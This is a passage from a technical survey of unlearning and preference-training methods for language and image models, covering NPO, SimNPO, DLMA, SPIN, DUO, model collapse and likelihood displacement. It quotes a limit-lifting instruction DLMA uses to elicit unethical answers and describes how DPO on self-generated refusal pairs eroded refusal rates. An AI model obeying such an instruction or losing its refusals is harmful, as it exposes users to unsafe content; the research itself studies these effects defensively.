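Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at β = 1 falls to 0.22.

Long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, however good they are. Dividing by the frozen model's probability removes this difference and leaves only the change that training made.

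### Keeping only the rejected answer

Forget text shows what the model shouldn't write but doesn't include a better alternative. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the preferred answer out of the DPO loss. What remains is the loss for Negative Preference Optimization (NPO):

−(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

This approaches zero as the student's probability for the forget text approaches zero. Gradient ascent minimizes log p(y), which has no such floor. The two methods push the weights in the same direction for any one example, but NPO multiplies the push by

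2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The table gives this weight at β = 0.1.

| r | NPO weight | Gradient ascent weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.77 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 | 1 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.002 | 1 |

Because r compares the probabilities of whole answers, a 50-token answer reaches a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ when each token becomes only about 37 percent less likely. NPO therefore weakens its updates while the changes to individual tokens are still moderate. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 for longer and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

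Zhang and colleagues proved how much this slows training for two-class logistic regression, assuming no more forget examples than input dimensions and little overlap between the examples. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Late in NPO training, multiplying the number of steps by a thousand therefore adds a roughly fixed distance. The weights still never converge, and the proof doesn't cover language models.

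The main experiments used Llama 2 7B and TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. Forget quality on TOFU is a p-value from a statistical test that compares the student with a model retrained without the forget text. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. When the task was to forget 5 percent of the authors, only versions of NPO passed this threshold. At 10 percent, only NPO with retain text passed it while keeping most of the model's general performance. After adjusting the weight of the retain loss, Zhang and colleagues also got values above the threshold at 50 and 90 percent.

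Training on retain text improved both forgetting and general performance, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this text preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The student then gives a fluent but wrong answer, as a retrained model would.

### Later results for NPO

These results made NPO a standard baseline in 2024, but newer methods have beaten it in many tests. In the comparisons described earlier, NPO removed almost none of the facts in the Hubble benchmark and far less knowledge of Harry Potter than DUET did.

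*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which three of NPO's four authors co-wrote, traces some of NPO's weaknesses to the frozen model. One problem is that r measures only relative change. If training lowers one answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.0009 and another's from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²³, both have r = 0.001 and NPO gives them the same weight, although the model was never likely to produce the second answer. On TOFU, NPO forgot the shorter half of the answers less well than the longer half, with forget qualities of 0.58 and 0.81. Another problem is that the weight is close to 1 for every example at the start, so NPO begins much like gradient ascent and can damage the model before it slows down.

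Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the frozen model from the forget loss. For an answer of n tokens, it replaces r^β with

p(y)^(β/n)

which is the typical probability of one token, raised to the power β. The gradient also has a factor of 1/n, so long answers get a smaller push. When forgetting 5 percent of TOFU, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, and general performance was nearly the same at 0.58 and 0.57. Both methods also trained on retain text.

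The gap was larger on MUSE-News, the test with BBC articles.

| Llama 2 7B | Reciting the forget text | Questions on the forget text | Questions on articles to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained without the forget text | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

NPO and SimNPO both nearly eliminated word-for-word recitation, reducing it well below the retrained model's level, but left much of the knowledge they were meant to remove. When Vasilev and colleagues ran NPO on the same benchmark, the model recited far more but kept more of its knowledge of the other articles. Training settings evidently matter at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

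Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, saw much more damage from NPO on TOFU, where general performance fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They attribute this to the loss, which treats every word of an answer as unwanted. But when they applied NPO only to the words GPT-4 marked as unwanted, performance still fell by 74 percent. They also argue that the model can make a token less likely by raising the logits of all the others, which disturbs predictions that should stay the same.

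One remedy lowers the unwanted token's logit relative to the frozen model's, while still training the student on the ordinary words in the forget text. It removed roughly as much unwanted knowledge as NPO and preserved much more of what the model was meant to keep. However, lowering a logit doesn't guarantee a lower probability, because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

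### Why rejecting every answer teaches nothing

A model can generate unlimited forget text for NPO, but training it to reject all of its own answers fails to remove its faults without new data, because those answers include good ones as well as bad ones.

Suppose the answers come from the frozen model, which is identical to the student at the start. Every ratio r is then 1, every NPO weight is 1, and the average gradient is

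sum over y of p(y) ∇ log p(y) = sum over y of ∇ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. For example, suppose a model gives answer A 70 percent of the time and answer B 30 percent. Rejecting A once lowers the log-odds of A by an amount proportional to 0.3, and rejecting B once raises them by an amount proportional to 0.7. A comes up more often, but each rejection of it has less effect, so the average change is proportional to 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

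Real training uses a limited number of samples, so the pushes don't cancel exactly. If ten samples contain eight As, the net push is against A. If they contain six, it is against B. The next question is whether later training corrects such accidents, and for this we need the curvature of the loss. For small changes,

average NPO loss ≈ starting loss − (2 − β)/4 · Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of r over the frozen model's answers. It is zero at the start and positive once the student's probabilities change. When β is below 2, which includes the usual 0.1, any small change in those probabilities lowers the loss. The starting point is a local maximum, like the top of a hill, so an accidental step in one direction leads to further steps the same way. In the example, once A has slipped to 60 percent, the average push makes it rarer still, and if it has risen to 80 percent, the push makes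 it more common. Noise decides which answer the model loses.

If we instead label the answers in each pair at random, DPO's average gradient at the start is again zero, but the starting point is now a minimum of the average loss. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the quantity inside σ, and moving that quantity away from zero raises the loss under one labeling more than it lowers it under the other. The student therefore learns nothing and stays near the frozen model, apart from noise.

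Training needs a way to separate the bad answers from the rest, and a filter is enough. If a detector flags some of the answers and we reject only those, the sum above covers only flagged answers and becomes ∇P(flagged), the gradient of their total probability. The first training steps therefore reduce the total probability of flagged answers, including acceptable answers flagged by mistake.

Prompting the frozen model to behave badly also gives training a direction. If the frozen model answers under such a prompt while the student sees only the plain question, their distributions differ and the pushes on the student no longer cancel. Rejecting these answers moves the student away from the prompted behavior, much as negated guidance does. A preferred answer can also provide a direction if it differs systematically from the rejected one.

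### Good and bad prompts

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces DLMA, which generates both answers in each preference pair by putting two different instructions before the same question. To reduce harmful answers, the first instruction tells the model to follow strict ethical guidelines, and the second tells it that it can generate any content regardless of ethics. The answer given under the first instruction becomes the preferred one, a₊, and the answer given under the second becomes the rejected one, a₋.

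Sampling is random, so the "good" answer sometimes turns out worse. DLMA checks each pair using the model's own probabilities:

S = log [p(a₊ | good) / p(a₊ | bad)] − log [p(a₋ | good) / p(a₋ | bad)]

This is the idea behind ELM's expert and novice prefixes, applied to whole answers. If a₊ is 20 times as likely under the good instruction as under the bad one, and a₋ is five times less likely, S is log 100, or about 4.6. DLMA then subtracts a multiple of S, kept within fixed limits, inside the DPO loss:

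−log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋ − β₁S)

Training has to push a pair with a high score further apart before its loss becomes small, and a doubtful pair has less effect. Liu and colleagues admit that it is hard to explain directly why S measures quality. They assume that, for any trait, there is a pair of prompts whose probabilities track that trait.

In one study, researchers taught Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, trained it further, and then used GPT-4 to compare its answers to safety questions with those of other models. Some of the comparisons were ties.

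| DLMA compared with | DLMA better | DLMA worse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 8% |
| Starting model with the good instruction | 47% | 18% |
| Context distillation | 42% | 15% |
| DLMA with one instruction for both answers | 53% | 24% |
| DLMA without the score S | 30% | 17% |
| DPO on human preferences | 45% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning on human preferences | 40% | 38% |

DLMA performed about as well as reinforcement learning on human preference data, although it used no human judgments. Most of the benefit came from using two contrasting instructions, and the score added a little more. The student also outperformed the starting model when that model was prompted with the good instruction. Context distillation only trains the student to match such a prompted model, while DPO can surpass it because it also trains the student away from answers generated under the bad instruction.

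Having the model judge its own answers in words worked less well. DLMA beat a method of this kind 56 to 8 percent on the same questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found one reason in *Just Say What You Want*. When they asked Mistral 7B to grade answers from its own model family out of five, it gave about 80 percent of them a four, so the grades were of little use for sorting good answers from bad.

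Xu and colleagues therefore also use two prompts, one asking for an answer worth 10 out of 10 and one asking for an answer with a lower score. They raise the lower score from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, so the student must learn finer distinctions. Each round starts from the latest student and uses it as the new reference, so the reference doesn't stay frozen. Their best model won 34.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness that corrects for answer length. The method also uses outside data, because the model first trains on existing preference pairs. Xu and colleagues found that this first stage led to larger gains later.

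### Who writes the preferred answer

When training a small chat model with 1.9 billion parameters for Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Index SLM Technical Report*) compared two sources of preferred answers to unsafe requests. One was a collection of refusals written by people. The other was the model itself, with a system prompt instructing it to refuse. In both cases, the rejected answer was the model's ordinary response.

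Li and colleagues chose refusals written by the model over human-written ones, which had high perplexity under the model. Training toward the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while training toward its own refusals didn't cause these problems. They describe these effects without giving measurements. A plausible explanation is that a refusal in unfamiliar wording teaches the model a new style along with the decision to refuse, because DPO doesn't separate the two. When the model writes both answers, they differ less in style, so more of the contrast concerns the decision.

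*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that always rejects the model's own answer and prefers the one in an existing dataset. After each round, the newly trained model generates the next set of rejected answers and serves as the next reference. Xu and colleagues criticize SPIN for not checking whether the model's answer is worse.

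When asked how people in Southampton commute, for example, the original model invented precise percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The answer in the dataset said that current data weren't available and described the options in general terms. After one round of training, the model also left out the percentages.

With an ideal student, one round of SPIN gives

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) [p_data(y) / p_old(y)]^(1/λ)

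where λ has the role of β. This is the guidance formula again, with 1/λ as the guidance scale. At λ = 1 the student matches the dataset, and at a smaller λ it overshoots. Once the model already matches the dataset, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes. Chen and colleagues proved that the starting point is then a minimum of the loss, as with randomly labeled pairs.

The SPIN experiments started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on the dataset. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, including gains of 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset raised the score by less than one point. The preferred answers come from conversations generated with OpenAI models, although the paper calls them human, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model. SPIN can only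 remove faults that the preferred answers don't share.

### Paired images

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) uses the image model itself to generate both pictures in each preference pair. For example, the rejected picture might show a nude woman in a forest, and the preferred one the same scene with the woman dressed. Training the model to reject the first picture alone could also teach it to avoid women and forests. Including the second makes it clear that only the nudity should change.

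Simply generating another picture with "dressed" in the prompt tends to change the whole scene. Their method, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), instead works as follows:

1. The model generates a picture for the prompt "naked".
2. DUO adds noise to it, going three quarters of the way to pure noise. This destroys the details but keeps the rough layout.
3. The model removes the noise with the prompt "dressed" and with "naked" as a negative prompt.
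4. An automatic nudity detector checks both pictures, and DUO generates new ones if the first shows no nudity or the second still does.

Park and colleagues made 256 pairs but found that 64 worked about as well. Apart from the prompts, the only outside input comes from the detector.

An image model can't easily compute the probability of a finished picture, so DUO compares denoising errors. For a picture with added noise ε, let

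D = ‖ε − student's prediction‖² − ‖ε − frozen model's prediction‖²

D is negative if the student removes the noise better than the frozen model. The loss is

−log σ(−β [D(safe picture) − D(unsafe picture)])

The student's performance improves on the safe picture relative to the unsafe one. DUO trains a LoRA adapter. Like ESD-u, it leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged so that the effect depends less on the prompt's wording.

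In early experiments, comparison with the frozen model didn't protect other images well enough, because the loss involves only noisy versions of the paired pictures and hardly constrains anything else. Park and colleagues added to the loss the squared difference between the student's and the frozen model's predictions for pure noise, where generation starts. With this term, the model still produced plausible pictures at a small β that had otherwise damaged ordinary images beyond recognition.

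On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DUO blocked nearly 90 percent of attempts to generate nudity under several kinds of attack. At β = 250, the FID for ordinary captions was 13.59, compared with 13.52 for the original model and 14.07 for ESD. Violence was harder to remove, and Park and colleagues had to train separate adapters for blood, suffering, guns and horror and then merge them. The merged model's FID rose to 18.28 at β = 500. At β = 1,000 the FID stayed at 13.37, but the model removed less violence. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) studies preference-based removal in image models that need only a few denoising steps.

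### Steering away from a weakened copy

*Self-NPO* (2025) uses a model's own images without a detector, a contrasting prompt or a preferred picture. Despite its name, it does almost the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' NPO. It trains a copy of the model to make worse images, then steers away from that copy during sampling:

(1 + w) · original(z, c) − w · weakened(z, no prompt)

This is classifier-free guidance with the weakened copy supplying the unconditional prediction. A negative prompt can replace the empty one.

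The copy trains on images made by the original model, which contain blurry details, distorted shapes and other faults. By the same argument about average gradients, training on exact samples from a model's own distribution would leave it unchanged on average, so the weakening must come from imperfections in sampling and training. This fits the paper's observation that deliberately corrupting the sampling process a little helps. The copy trains on partly generated images to save computation.

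The copy can't become too weak, however, because guidance multiplies the difference between the two predictions. If the predictions were independent noise with a variance of 1, their combination would have a variance of 2w² + 2w + 1. At w = 6.5 (the common guidance scale of 7.5), the variance would be 98.5. The method works only while the two models make similar predictions and differ mainly in their faults.

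The next table gives scores for Stable Diffusion XL on four automatic measures of image quality and human preference. Higher scores are better. Diffusion-NPO is an earlier method that trains its second model to produce what people dislike, using reversed preferences from human labels or a reward model.

| Version | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.06 | 28.04 | 0.625 | 6.114 |
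| With Diffusion-NPO | 22.25 | 28.98 | 0.683 | 6.136 |
| With Self-NPO | 22.26 | 28.24 | 0.670 | 6.226 |

Self-NPO improved all four scores. It matched or beat Diffusion-NPO on two of them without any preference labels, but gained much less on HPSv2.1.

This doesn't remove a named behavior. Training on the model's own images amplifies whatever faults those images have, and the procedure doesn't target nudity or a painter's style. A well-drawn nude isn't a fault by this standard, so steering away from the weakened copy could even improve it. The original weights also stay the same, and users need both models to get the benefit. Steering away from a specific behavior requires a copy that shows more of it, such as the unsafe adapter that Liao and colleagues trained for Signed Rectified Flow.

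## When training destroys the model's output

When training destroys a model's output, a language model may answer every question with one repeated word, and an image model may produce only patterns. A single training run can cause this even when the targets come from a frozen model, if the loss never reaches a minimum or moves probability to the wrong outputs. The same can happen if the targets change along with the student, or if a model trains on its own output round after round.

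### Losses with no end point

Gradient ascent lowers log p without limit, where p is the student's probability for the next token of the forget text. The gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p, which is one millionth when p is 99.9999 percent and 0.99 when p is 1 percent. Training therefore barely affects strongly memorized text at first and pushes the logit down hardest once the token is already unlikely. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes both problems and warns that the growing gradients can eventually make the model collapse.

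In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), gradient ascent without retain text ruined the model's predictions on other text within tens of steps. The model's general performance score fell to zero and its output became noise. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can make a network's weights and gradients grow without bound, and proposes keeping the adapter weights within fixed limits.

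Standard scores can hide such a collapse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 1B forget some of the invented authors in TOFU. When asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model repeated "always" over and over. Three common measures of remaining knowledge all scored this answer 0.00, the best possible result.

Training toward a fixed target avoids this problem because the gradient falls to zero as the model reaches the target. If the model gives a token probability p and the target is t, the gradient on the token's logit is p − t. For a token at 1 percent with a target of 0.2 percent, that is only 0.008. UNDIAL and ESD use fixed targets, so their training has an end point, while NPO only slows down.

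Some newer losses give gradient ascent an end point. *BLADE* (2026) makes the model's predictions more uncertain, but only up to a set share of the maximum uncertainty. *H2DF* (2026) sets a lower limit a and an upper limit b for the student's loss s on the forget text. The push toward a higher loss is

σ((a − s)/τ) − γ σ((s − b)/τ)

where τ sets how sharply the push changes at the limits and γ sets how strongly it reverses above b. With a = 2, b = 3, τ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the push is about 1 at s = 1, zero at s = 2.5 and −1 at s = 4. The aim is to bring the loss to the level of similar text that the model never trained on. Limiting the push doesn't limit how strongly the model responds to it, however, so a large learning rate could still do damage.

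Training can ruin a model's output even when the loss has an end point. ELM's erasure loss uses fixed targets, but Zephyr learned to write gibberish when trained on it without the fluency loss.

### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose a model chooses among four tokens and we use gradient ascent to make D less likely. If we update the logits directly with a learning rate of 1, each step lowers D's logit by 1 − p, where p is D's probability, and raises every other logit by that token's own probability.

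| Token | Before | Change in logit | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.70 | 80% | 99.2% |
| B | 20% | +0.20 | 14% | 0.6% |
| C | 9% | +0.09 | 6% | 0.2% |
| D, unwanted | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% | 0.0001% |

The first step lowers D by 0.8 percentage points but raises A by about 10. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which were harmless. A fixed target with D at 0.2 percent and the others rescaled would have left A at 70.6 percent, B at 20.2 and C at 9.1.

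A token's probability falls if its own logit falls or if other tokens' logits rise. Among those, raising the logit of the most likely token has the most effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that for a single prediction, a step of gradient ascent to suppress an unwanted token always raises the probability of the most likely other token. The rest tend to lose probability, especially if the unwanted token was already unlikely. The thesis calls this the squeezing effect.

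Lowering the probability of a likely token is safer. If we lower A instead of D, one step changes the probabilities to about 60, 28, 11 and 1 percent, so B, C and D all become more likely. Training a model to reject text it would hardly ever write is therefore riskier than training it to reject its own typical answers.

DPO can cause squeezing even though it raises one answer while lowering another. For a single token, the side effects of raising and lowering cancel. But "I think" and "I don't believe" share only their first word, so from the third word on, the model predicts each answer from a different context and the cancellation weakens. The thesis tested this with a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training it to raise the probability of random sequences made its predictions flatter. Also training it to lower the probability of an equal number of random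 sequences made its predictions more concentrated than before training.

The same thing happened in DPO experiments on six language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers eventually fell. In one run, the log-probability of the model's own top choices, summed over an answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. These top choices don't necessarily form a good answer, and a model that concentrates on them is more likely to repeat itself.

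One remedy is to train the model on both answers before starting DPO, so that the rejected answer is no longer unlikely. The model started out slightly worse, but after four passes of DPO its answers beat those of the ordinary version in 69 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 percent of those judged by Claude.

Later work has proposed other remedies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces squeezing in a softmax with no neural network, then reduces the learning rate when a rejected answer is already unlikely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calculates each gradient after shifting the output layer's weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Its theory predicts that this slows the growth of the top token's probability, and in tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B it stopped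 the most confident answers from becoming more probable. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL term that stop DPO from driving the probabilities of both answers toward zero.

Reinforcement learning can also cause squeezing, because it penalizes wrong answers. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the most likely line of reasoning then displaces other valid ones.

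In unlearning, squeezing can also make a paraphrase of the fact the model was supposed to forget more likely. After Li and colleagues used NPO on one invented author, the model still answered correctly that she "mainly writes in English". The probability score for the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, so by this measure the removal had worked. Their remedy also lowers the probability of the student's own most confident tokens or answers for the same question. The earlier argument that a model learns nothing from having all its answers rejected doesn't apply here, because these answers aren't a representative sample.

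### When safety training makes refusals rarer

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which preference training makes the preferred answer less likely. This can happen because DPO only has to raise the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. If the preferred answer falls from 60 to 30 percent and the rejected one from 30 to 1 percent, the loss improves, but 59 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers.

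They first tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each run used DPO on one prompt and two one-word answers. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
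| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 85% → 1% | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 65% → 44% | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

The first case is harmless because the answer keeps its meaning. In the others, training the model to prefer one of two similar words also made words with the opposite meaning more likely.

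A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its internal state and that token's vector, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Training shifts the internal state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors have one component for negation and one for time, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Shifting the internal state by the difference, (−0.5, −1), changes the logit of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

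For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over the preferred answer to get A, and over the rejected answer to get B. Their similarity score is

A · B − A · A

A higher score predicts more displacement. When training pairs were grouped by this score and each of three models was trained on each group, the probability of the preferred answers fell more for groups with higher scores. The number of edits between the two texts in a pair didn't predict this drop.

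The most worrying experiment used preference pairs made from the models' own answers. Each model generated two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above a compliant answer, and a reward model ranked pairs of the same type. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

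DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma 2B and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama 3 8B. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The reference model stayed frozen, so freezing it doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate above its original level instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less. Training on pairs in which both answers complied also lowered the refusal rate, so the problem doesn't require pairs of refusals.

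Self-generated pairs are therefore safer when the two answers differ in the behavior that should change. In Irpan and colleagues' DPO baseline, for example, each pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer. DLMA uses opposing instructions to make the answers differ, but a model that refuses under both would still produce two similar answers.

### Targets that follow the student

The failures described so far can all occur in a single run with a frozen teacher, the model that supplies the targets. Other failures occur only when the teacher changes during training.

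As before, d is the gap between an image model's prompted prediction and its unconditional prediction u, so ESD's target is u − ηd. If u never changes and the student learns its target exactly, the gap after one round is −ηd. If each student then becomes the teacher for the next round, the gap after k rounds is (−η)^k d. The table starts with a gap of 0.3.

| η | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
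|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.075 | −0.0375 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 2.7 | −8.1 |

When η is below 1, the gap shrinks toward zero. When η is 1, the second round fully restores the unwanted concept. When η is above 1, the predictions move further from anything the original model would predict.

The result changes if the student replaces the teacher before reaching its target. If it has covered a share s of the distance, the new gap is

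[1 − s(1 + η)] d

The gap shrinks whenever s is less than 2/(1 + η), which is one half at η = 3. If the teacher follows the student at every small step, the gap shrinks smoothly to zero. The erasure strength then affects only how fast it shrinks, and the subtracted target becomes a neutral one.

A teacher that is a slow running average of the student also ends there, but takes longer. If the teacher moves 0.1 percent of the way toward the student at each step, and the student matches its targets, then at η = 1 the teacher's gap shrinks by about 0.2 percent per step. About 14 percent of the gap remains after 1,000 steps. The student would first overshoot and then return to neutral, so the result would depend on when training stopped.

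In a real model, the unconditional prediction u can change too. SDD's loss is zero whenever the student's conditional and unconditional predictions agree, even if both are bad. This may explain why some of its students generated patterns and plain backgrounds. Using the frozen model's unconditional prediction as the target would rule out this way of reaching zero loss.

With language models, repeating UNDIAL's subtraction from a new teacher each round lowers the targeted token's probability without limit. At γ = 5, a probability of 90 percent falls to about 6 percent, then 0.04 percent, then 0.0003 percent. Unilogit avoids this because it uses a fixed target probability.

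Experiments confirm that a teacher can follow its student too closely. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer chemistry questions, varying only how often they updated the teacher's weights. The teacher was an earlier copy of the student that also received feedback on the student's answers.

| Teacher's weights | Accuracy after 100 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps |
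|---|---|---|
| Copied from the student every step | Stopped at step 16 | |
| Copied every 2 steps | 22.5% | |
| Copied every 10 steps | 66.9% | |
| Copied every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| Running average, 4% per step | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Frozen | 69.7% | |
| Copied only after checks | | 80.6% |

When the teacher copied the student every step, answers grew to nearly 17,000 tokens by step 14. Copying every 50 steps was the best schedule in the short test, but training collapsed at step 189 of the longer one. Guo and colleagues argue that a scheduled update can copy the student when it is performing badly, after which the teacher reinforces the fault. Their alternative waits a minimum number of steps and then copies the student only if its reward has improved and its longest answers aren't unusually long. It updated the teacher three times in 300 steps. The longer comparison doesn't include a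 frozen teacher, so it can't show whether the checks are better than never updating.

The best choice of teacher varies between tasks. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), which trains an image model, a frozen teacher did about as well at first as a slow-moving average of the student, but reached a lower final score. A faster average, which took in 10 percent of the student per step, badly damaged the images. In *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), a frozen teacher beat an average on all three datasets.

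### Repeated training on a model's own output

Repeatedly copying a model can gradually remove detail, even without subtraction. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies a model that fits a curve to data with a penalty on complexity. Each new model fits the previous model's predictions instead of the data. The paper proves that every round further limits the basic shapes the model can use to build its curve.

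As a simplified example, suppose each round of training keeps 90 percent of a broad trend and 50 percent of a fine detail. After five rounds, 59 percent of the trend remains but only 3 percent of the detail. The first rounds may help if the detail was mostly noise, but later ones remove real structure. This theory doesn't predict collapse from a single round of fine-tuning, because a student that starts as an exact copy already matches the frozen model's unedited predictions and has nothing to learn from them.

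Training on samples can also reduce variety by chance. If a model gives a certain answer 1 percent of the time, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 samples will not include it. A new model that learned only from those samples would never give that answer. When each model in a chain learns only from samples of the previous one, the answer's probability stays the same on average, but in any one chain the answer eventually disappears or becomes the only one given.

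Image models have an additional problem, because people usually generate training images with classifier-free guidance. If a student learned the guided prediction exactly and u stayed fixed, the gap d would become αd. At α = 2, the gap would double each round, which is the same kind of growth as ESD's gap shows when η is above 1.

*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) tried such a loop with Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving every generated image the same reward. Training was highly unstable. At a guidance scale of 4, the images became oversaturated and developed geometric patterns, and at 2 they became blurry. The oversaturation is consistent with the growing gap, but the blur isn't, so the simple calculation is incomplete.

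*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) studies a loop in which each round finetunes the original model on images from the previous round. Image quality still declined, so restarting from the original weights isn't enough if errors can build up in the data. ESD's self-generated latents are less risky because the targets come from the frozen model, so the model being trained doesn't automatically learn to imitate a flaw in a latent.

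### Damage from a single round with a frozen teacher

A student can still learn a harmful way of answering from a frozen teacher. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the solutions to math problems and trained a student to match the teacher's predictions without seeing those solutions. The student became much worse at solving new problems, although its output stayed readable.

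The cause seems to be that a model expresses little doubt when it is given the solution. On 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 13,054 tokens without help and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times. With the full solution, it wrote 1,873 tokens and used such words about 9 times.

Kim and colleagues then trained two copies of this model, each on 800 of the model's own correct answers. One copy trained on answers written without help, and the other on answers written with access to the solution.

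| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution | 20.2% | 65.5% |

On-policy self-distillation with a frozen teacher also lowered the AIME score, by about 40 percent. Using a running average as the teacher, which took in 5 percent of the student per step, lowered the score more, probably because each more confident student made the next teacher more confident too. To test the explanation, Kim and colleagues penalized words of doubt during ordinary reinforcement learning, and scores fell again, though by less.

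The same kind of training had improved results on chemistry questions, which covered only six types of problem. Confident, short answers may work well when new questions resemble the training questions, but may fail when a model has to notice and correct its own mistakes.

A prompt that only tells the teacher to refuse harmful requests contains no solutions, so it should do less damage of this kind. OPSA's small losses on reasoning tests fit this expectation. A prompt that supplies the correct answer to replace an unwanted one is riskier, even if every answer the teacher gives is right.

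## How removal changes behavior that should stay

A model can still write fluently after a removal but lose behavior it should have kept. The loss compares the student with its target only on the training inputs, but the student uses the same weights for every input, so changing the weights for one prompt also changes its predictions for others.

Suppose a model has two weights and each prompt is a pair of numbers. The output is the first number times the first weight plus the second number times the second weight. The unwanted prompt is (1, 0), a related prompt is (0.8, 0.6) and an unrelated prompt is (0, 1). The smallest weight change that lowers the unwanted output by 1 is a change of −1 in the first weight. This also lowers the related output by 0.8. If training must also keep the related output fixed, the second weight has to change by +1.33, which raises the output on the unrelated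 prompt, which nobody checked, by 1.33. Large models have many more weights, so they can more easily avoid such conflicts, but the loss doesn't penalize changes on prompts it doesn't include.

### Where drift comes from

Some drift occurs because the model handles a wanted and an unwanted concept similarly. This is probably why ESD damaged other object classes, and why Adaptive Guided Erasure protects the concepts closest to the one it erases. *DUSK* (2025) tested this with documents that share some of their facts. It used gradient ascent and NPO to remove one set of documents, with a penalty that kept the student close to the original model on the other set. Knowledge of the shared facts was still 43 percent lower with gradient ascent and 46 percent lower with NPO than in a model retrained without the unwanted documents.

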